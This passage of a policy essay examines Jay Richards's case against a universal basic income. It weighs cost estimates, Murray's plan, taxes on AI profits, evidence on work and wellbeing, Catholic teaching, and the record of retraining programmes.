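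The evidence so far supports Richards's claim that unconditional money reduces work, but most recipients keep working. The reduction also adds little to the cost of the payments. Vivalt and colleagues estimate the lost tax revenue at about 4 cents for each dollar paid out. Bernhard and colleagues estimate it at about 7.5 percent of the payments in Germany, though their range of plausible values includes zero. The cost of the payments themselves is a much larger problem.

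### Gross and net cost

Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3 trillion. That was about 75 percent of all federal spending when they wrote, as Pacific Standard's *A Universal Basic Income Might Hurt Poor People More Than Help* reports, and without cuts elsewhere it "would require nearly doubling federal tax revenue". *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges* (2019) estimates that a payment of $10,000 would cost about $2.5 trillion and argues that the money would do more good if it went to people with low incomes.

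These are gross costs, the payment multiplied by the number of people who get it. Much of the money would go to people who immediately pay it back in tax. The net cost counts only what people receive beyond the extra tax they pay. Take three people who earn $20,000, $48,000 and $76,000, and give each of them $12,000 funded by a 25 percent tax:

| Earnings | Payment | Tax | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
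| $20,000 | $12,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 gain |
| $48,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | None |
| $76,000 | $12,000 | $19,000 | $7,000 loss |

The scheme has a gross cost of $36,000 but moves only $7,000 from one person to another. *The Cost of Basic Income* (2024) applies this reasoning to a UBI of $20,000 and calculates a net cost of roughly $1.8 trillion a year, about 32 percent of the $5.7 trillion gross cost.

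The net figure is the better measure of how much people who pay for a UBI would give up, but using it does not change the tax rate. In the example, the government redistributes only $7,000, but it still has to take 25 cents of every dollar that anyone earns, and that rate weakens the incentive to work. Supporters who cite the low net cost therefore answer part of Richards's third premise but not his second.

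Richards is right that a UBI would add "trillions" to government spending. In 2019 he said it would also add trillions to the deficit, which would be true only if Congress didn't raise taxes to match. That claim therefore depends on a prediction about politicians, though a reasonable one given how large the tax increase would have to be.

### Murray's plan

Charles Murray's plan avoids most of the new taxes by abolishing other programmes. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Case for Free Money* (2018), everyone over 21 would get $13,000 a year and have to spend $3,000 of it on health insurance against catastrophic costs. The government would begin to tax the grant back once a person's income reached $30,000. It would end Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid, welfare programmes and other transfers.

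Murray's plan appeals to Richards partly because it "would cost less than what we spend now". But Murray, using 2014 figures, estimated that the grants would cost $2.6 trillion and that abolishing existing programmes would save $2.2 trillion, leaving a shortfall of $400 billion. He expected the plan to save money later, because spending on the old programmes would grow faster. That may have happened by 2026, but Richards does not mention that the plan would cost more at first.

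The plan would also improve many poor people's incentives to work. Someone who took a $20,000 job would keep the whole grant and lose no other benefits. The income effect would remain, but many people who now depend on several programmes would have less money than before, which would give them a harsher reason to work.

Critics mainly object that a UBI could leave poor people worse off. Hoynes and Rothstein find that it would send a much larger share of transfers to households without children, elderly members or disabled members, and more to middle-income households than to poor ones. Robert Greenstein, founder of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that studies programmes for the poor, argued in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *The Case Against a Universal Basic Income* that a UBI would more likely increase poverty than reduce it. Under Murray's plan, a retired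 woman with no savings would have $10,000 a year left after buying her insurance. The average retired worker now gets about twice that from Social Security alone, and Medicare pays for routine care as well as catastrophes.

Those losses help explain why Richards expects Congress to keep the old programmes and add a UBI to them. Murray largely agrees. He wants a constitutional amendment to forbid all other transfers, because he does not trust politicians to keep to the bargain, and he told the Washington Examiner that "it's never going to be enacted the way I want". Supporters on the left mostly want to keep Social Security and Medicare. Andy Stern, a former union president, proposed $12,000 a year for adults under 65, at a cost of about $2.5 trillion. He would fund it with new taxes and by ending many antipoverty programmes, but not Social Security. Stern's plan falls between replacing all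 the old programmes and simply adding to them, but it also suggests that Richards is right about which programmes would survive.

### If machines can pay for it

Some advocates answer the cost objection by proposing to tax AI profits or the machines themselves. Rothstein told the Washington Post, in remarks that Slashdot reproduced, that "the only way to pay for UBI is to massively tax" the rich people who own the machines. He doubted that they would accept this, and said it was "a nice surprise" to hear Musk calling for such payments.

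In his 2019 essay, Richards objected to plans of this kind, writing that a dictator could seize the billionaires' wealth and pay for a UBI for a year or two, but would then have nothing left to take. That is a good objection to a single confiscation of wealth. A yearly tax on profits could continue for as long as the profits did, though a high rate might discourage investment or drive companies abroad. Competition might also limit the revenue by forcing AI companies to pass their savings on to customers, as Richards expects businesses to do. There would then be less profit to tax, although everyone's money would buy more.

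How much a tax on AI could raise depends on how far automation goes. Today, no such tax could raise enough to double workers' incomes. A tax of about 1 percent on income from machines would be enough if that income were 99 times what all workers together earn, as it eventually could be in Restrepo's model.

The harm done by discouraging work depends on automation in the same way. According to a 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution, if the United States had introduced a UBI soon after 1900, some of the farm workers who later left for factories would have stopped working instead, and the country would have had fewer cars and washing machines. The essay assumes a larger effect than the trials can establish, but even a fall in employment of four percentage points among the roughly 200 million Americans of working age would mean eight million fewer people with jobs.

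That loss would be serious if employers needed those people, but much less so if machines could do the same work for very little, as in the example of a machine that could do the clerk's hour of filing for $3. The Hoover essay predicts that new jobs will appear, but it accepts that if AI destroyed a large share of jobs overall, output would soar, a UBI would be easier to finance, and "we could do it then".

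Richards's second premise is therefore strongest in the future he expects, in which AI disrupts many occupations but leaves valuable work for people to move into. A payment that kept them from moving would then leave some of that work undone, and one as large as Musk's "universal high income" would probably stop more people than $1,000 a month did. If AI did most of the work, the premise would be much weaker, and the objection to a UBI's cost would be weaker too. To oppose a UBI in that world, Richards would have to show that people need to work even if their output is no longer needed.

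## Work, purpose and the responses Richards prefers

Richards thinks people need to work for their own sake, whatever their output is worth to others. One of his reasons is religious. He told Human Progress that a creative God made human beings in his image "to create value that wasn't there before". In his 2026 column he argues from happiness instead, and ends by saying that no government cheque can provide the "deeper happiness" of earned success. Arthur Brooks, a former president of the American Enterprise Institute, popularised the term "earned success".

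Richards also writes that societies have been reducing scarcity for over two centuries, yet "depression, anxiety, suicide, and social isolation keep rising". Over so long a period, this is wrong for suicide, at least. The American suicide rate was higher in the Great Depression than it is now, reached a low around 2000, and then rose by about a third in less than two decades. The recent rise does suggest that wealth alone does not prevent despair, but most working-age Americans had jobs during those years, so by the same reasoning jobs do not prevent it either.

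He then quotes Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that a UBI "would turn people into zoo animals to be farmed by the state". The comparison is weak for a modest UBI, because people who receive $1,000 a month can take any job they like and no official checks how they live. Michael Tanner of the libertarian Cato Institute has argued that existing welfare is more paternalistic, because it "often treats the poor like 10-year-olds receiving an allowance". Andreessen's remark has more force against Musk's universal high income, because if most people had no other income, they would depend on whoever set the amount. That worry is about political power, however, and could remain even if people were busy and happy.

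### Jobs, useful activity and earned income

Richards often treats having a job, doing something of value and earning one's income as the same thing. A father at home with two small children has no job and lives on his wife's wages, but few people would call his days purposeless. A retired teacher who runs a reading group has no job either, but she earned at least part of her pension years ago, so Richards could say she is still enjoying earned success.

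Heirs are a harder case for Richards. An heir who lives on dividends and spends his time on holiday has no job, does little of value and earned none of the money. This is the life Richards fears for people on a UBI. But another heir might use the same dividends to run an animal shelter, in which case unearned money would make useful work possible. Richards could reply that an inheritance comes from a family that can attach expectations to it, while a UBI comes from a state that asks for nothing in return. He would then be objecting to who gives the money, and would have dropped the claim that income must be earned.

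Supporters of a UBI add that everyone's income is partly unearned. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, whom Miller (2019) interviewed for the Catholic magazine America, argues that people benefit very unequally from nature, past inventions and accumulated capital. He regards a UBI as each person's share of a gift that nobody alive earned.

Richards sometimes uses the broader idea of work himself. He explained in his interview that by the need to work he meant a need to create value, which the father and the second heir both do. Swanson and Richards also welcome the possibility that AI could free Americans from drudgery and give them more time for "family, true leisure, and spiritual life". A UBI could buy some of that time. A mother who used it to give up a Sunday shift and take her children to church would be doing what they hope for. Their objection must therefore be that most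 people would use the time badly. Recipients in the American trial spent most of the time they gained on leisure, but a record of hours does not show whether it was "true leisure", so the trial cannot settle this.

### What people lose when they lose a job

Losing a job harms people more than the lost pay would explain. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, followed German men over several years and found that lost income accounted for only a small part of the fall in life satisfaction that came with unemployment.

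Hussam, Kelley, Lane and colleagues (2022) separated money from work more directly in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*. In Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, they gave some people paid work and others a similar amount of cash, and compared both with a group that got neither. Work improved wellbeing much more than cash did. This is good evidence for Richards's claim that a cheque cannot replace work, though people in the camps had few other ways to fill their days. It gives less support to his emphasis on earning, because two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay.

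Part of the harm seems to come from shame. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they had no more work than before. This is probably because society no longer expected them to have a job. A UBI would not necessarily remove that shame while most other people still had jobs, but the expectation might fade if AI left most people without one.

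Results on wellbeing from the basic-income trials are mixed. Finnish recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group, but less than a third of each group answered the survey. In the American trial, recipients' stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement then faded. Richards could cite that as a sign that money does not bring lasting happiness, but it does not support his stronger prediction that a UBI would trap millions in "dependency and purposelessness", since recipients did not end up worse off than the comparison group. Most of them also kept their jobs, so the trial did not test life without work.

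### How supporters answer the purpose argument

Many supporters accept that people need purpose and say a secure income helps them find it. Martin Luther King Jr., who called for a guaranteed income in the 1960s, thought dignity would flourish when people could make their own decisions and count on a stable income. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, told Harvard graduates in 2017 that society should measure progress partly by how many people have a role they find meaningful, and that a UBI could give everyone "a cushion to try new things". Miller reports that Andrew Yang expects a UBI to help displaced workers retrain and to support women who work at home.

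Musk is less confident about this than his posts on income suggest. At a technology conference in Paris in 2024, he asked whether life would have meaning if machines could do everything better than people, and suggested people might still have a role in giving AI meaning. In 2025 he predicted that work would become optional, like growing your own vegetables when you could buy them.

The gardening comparison answers only part of Richards's objection. Gardeners can be absorbed in their work and proud of the result, but nobody depends on their gardens for food. Richards thinks creating value means attending to other people's needs, and many people do want to be needed. Paid work is one way to be needed, but a small child would still need a parent even if a machine could cook better meals, and a sick friend would still need company. Richards would have to explain why such ties, which he praises,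 could not give enough people a purpose.

### Catholic teaching on work and income

Richards's religious argument closely resembles John Paul II's in *Laborem Exercens*, a 1981 encyclical (a letter of papal teaching). John Paul also held that God made people in his image and called them to work. But he defined work as "any activity by man, whether manual or intellectual", and he recommended family allowances or grants for mothers who devote themselves to their families. He described unemployment benefits as a duty that follows from "the right to life and subsistence". None of these payments is a UBI, since each depends on a person's circumstances, but his support for them shows that someone can value work highly and still favor public money for people without jobs.

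Swanson and Richards quote the encyclical's statement that technology is "undoubtedly man's ally". They stop just before John Paul II warns that it can become "almost his enemy", for instance when it deprives many workers of their jobs or of satisfaction in their work.

Pope Francis came closer to endorsing a basic income. In *Letter of His Holiness Pope Francis to the Popular Movements*, written in April 2020 during the first pandemic lockdowns, Francis (2020) suggested to street vendors, small farmers, carers and others without a steady income that it might be time to consider a "universal basic wage" that would "acknowledge and dignify" their work. This would reward work that markets pay badly or not at all, so it does not conflict with Richards's belief in the value of work. Later that year, in his book *Let Us Dream*, Francis went further and recommended exploring an unconditional payment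 to all citizens, partly so that workers could refuse jobs that kept them poor.

Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), discusses unemployment under the heading of the dignity of work "at a time of digital transition". Swanson and Richards cite him on the limits of regulation, but not as an authority against a UBI. They quote his remark that the issue "is not limited to regulation", along with his call for rules strong enough to uphold justice and curb the distorting effects of technological power.

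Catholic theologians disagree about UBI. Kate Ward of Marquette University told Miller that work in the Catholic tradition includes rearing a child, gardening and volunteering, and that a UBI would make room for all of this. David Cloutier, of the Catholic University of America, found it "troubling" to accept an economy in which people don't work. He also objected that a UBI gives money to people who don't need it when the poor should come first. Richards can therefore find Catholic support for his position, but the dignity of work alone doesn't establish it.

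### Richards's advice to workers

Most of what Richards offers instead of a UBI is advice. The Acton Institute's review quotes his claim that each of five virtues "matches a feature of the information economy", and the book gives each pair its own chapter:

| Virtue | Feature of the economy | What it asks of a worker |
|---|---|---|
| Courage | Disruption | Leave a declining town or trade |
| Antifragility | Exponential change | Grow stronger through setbacks |
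| Altruism | Digital goods and services | Look for what others need before following a passion |
| Collaboration | Hyper-connectivity | Learn to help people work well together |
| Creative freedom | Ever more information | Practise until one can make something new |

Some of the pairs fit better than others. Disruption clearly calls for courage, but altruism would be as useful on a farm as in a digital business. Richards regards creative freedom as the chief virtue. In a talk transcribed in Mind Matters' *AI vs. the Pandemic*, he illustrates it with a girl who practises the piano every day for ten years until she is free to play Rachmaninoff. This is a good example of discipline, but the girl can develop her skill because other people pay for her food and lessons.

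In his interview, Richards recommends a liberal arts education that includes close reading, logic and numeracy, along with technical side skills such as social media management or "a couple of coding classes". He reasons that younger people are likely to do five or six quite different things in their careers, so they should learn to adapt rather than expect any one technical skill to last. This makes sense for a 19-year-old student, but a 50-year-old warehouse worker with a family to support can hardly start again with a liberal arts degree.

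Richards's advice to move to where work is also seems hard to reconcile with his reliance on families and churches. Econlib contrasts it with the view of Thomas Woods, a free-market writer who suggests that the state grew partly because mobile Americans lost the help of their extended families. Richards replies that travel is now easier and safer, and that moving doesn't mean leaving family and friends forever. But a grandmother 800 miles away cannot collect a child from school, and people at a family's new church may not know that the family needs help.

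### Retraining and new businesses

Richards gives much less space to public policy. In his 2026 column he calls for measures that encourage "flexibility, retraining, and entrepreneurship", and he calls for much the same in the 2019 essay. Neither piece specifies a programme, a budget or who would qualify. Swanson and Richards ask how to help workers and families adjust, but leave the question open because they want to describe the situation before choosing policies.

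He was slightly more specific in July 2018, when the Trump administration announced a training initiative. According to Mind Matters' *Jay Richards asks, can training for an AI future be trusted to bureaucrats?* (2018), he wanted workers to get continuous training "without going into debt" and new firms to start without much fuss. He thought the initiative sounded good but feared it would become another misguided bureaucracy, or large companies would use it to gain a regulatory advantage. He did not explain who would pay for the training if neither the workers nor a government programme did.

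Federal policy has since become more specific than his proposals. *Promises and Progress*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two executive orders from April 2025. One promotes AI education in schools and training for teachers, and the other supports skilled trades and registered apprenticeships.

Evaluations give him reason both to favour training and to distrust much of what the government has funded. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson et al., 2017) reports a large randomised trial of the main federal programmes. Personal help from staff raised earnings, but access to training funds added no measurable gain within 30 months.

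Programmes that train people for particular industries have done better. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth, Hendra and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that screen applicants, teach skills local employers want and help with problems such as childcare. Earnings rose by between an eighth and a third, mainly because people moved into better-paid occupations. The screening limits how far these results apply, since it turns away many of the people who would struggle most.

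In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey, Ni and colleagues (2025) used records of 1.6 million spells of federally supported training between 2012 and 2023 to compare trainees with similar people who had only had help with job searches. Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI gained from training, though about 25 percent less than other workers. Those who trained for occupations that use AI heavily gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. This supports Richards's preference for broad skills, although nearly all the training took place before language models could do much office work.

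Flexibility is the least clear of his three policies. It could mean that workers can change occupations easily, or that employers can dismiss them easily. The Council on Foreign Relations proposed a similar programme, rejecting a UBI in favour of preparing workers for a changing job market. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2018), in *Automation and American Leadership*, argued that it proposed to meet the challenge of precarious work "by making people more precarious". Denmark has reduced this insecurity by combining easy dismissal with generous unemployment benefits and retraining, but Richards proposes no such benefits.

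### The two years between jobs

This omission matters most for the worker Richards described in his interview, who has lost a job, cannot pay the mortgage and will not find new work for two years. Suppose she is an accountant whose mortgage costs $2,000 a month, or $48,000 over the two years. In most states, her unemployment insurance would end within 26 weeks. A sector-based course might raise her later earnings, but it would not cover her mortgage while she studied. Her family or church might help for some months, if they had the money and had not been hit by the same closure.

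A UBI of $1,000 a month would cover half her mortgage and would continue when she found a job. It would also go to all her neighbours who had kept their jobs, which is why it costs so much. For the same money, the government could give displaced workers far more than a UBI would, and for longer than unemployment insurance now does. But a benefit that ended when she started work would give her less reason to accept a job than a UBI would. A fixed sum for two years, which she could keep if she found work sooner, would avoid much of that problem and cost less than paying everyone.

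Many of Richards's measures could accompany either kind of payment. Simpler rules for new firms cost the government little, and a trainee with a secure income can finish a course without borrowing for food. The G.I. Bill combined similar support with cash payments after the Second World War. It offered veterans free college and cheap loans, and paid those who were unemployed $20 a week for up to a year. Richards could accept that model without accepting a UBI, since the veterans had earned the help through their service and the weekly payments were temporary.

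The measures would compete for money. If Congress raised taxes enough to fund a UBI, it might have little left for training, and if it paid for good training, it might see less need for a UBI. Richards also has to resolve a conflict of principle. In his 2019 essay he wrote that paying people not to work is "the very last thing the government should do". Taken literally, that rules out ordinary unemployment benefits too, and would leave the accountant with nothing from the government until she found a job.
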